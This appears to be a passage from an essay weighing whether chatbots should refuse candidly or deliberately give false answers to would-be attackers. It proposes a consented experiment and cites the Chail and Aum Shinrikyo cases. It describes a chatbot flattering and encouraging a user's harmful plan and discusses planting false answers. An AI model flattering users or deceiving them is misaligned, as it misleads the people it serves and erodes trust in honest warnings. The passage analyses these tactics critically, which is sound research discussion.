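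Making chatbots more candid can reduce false confidence with fewer drawbacks. A model can refuse to help without praising the user's plan or giving the kind of encouragement that Chail received before he went to Windsor Castle. Researchers could test candour in the sewing study by giving some people a chatbot that flatters them and others one that assesses their work frankly. They could also have a chatbot refuse to explain one step in making the jacket to some participants and explain it wrongly to others, as long as everyone agreed beforehand to the possibility of false answers and learned the truth afterwards. This would show whether misled people waste more time than people who get a refusal.

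Deceiving attackers would also make them less likely to believe honest information. Asahara reportedly came to think that American warnings about biological weapons had been a lure, and buyers of red mercury could take official denials as signs of a cover-up. If attackers knew that AI companies planted false answers, they could dismiss a real trial that found only small gains as another trick. They might also ignore a correct warning that their work could poison people nearby.
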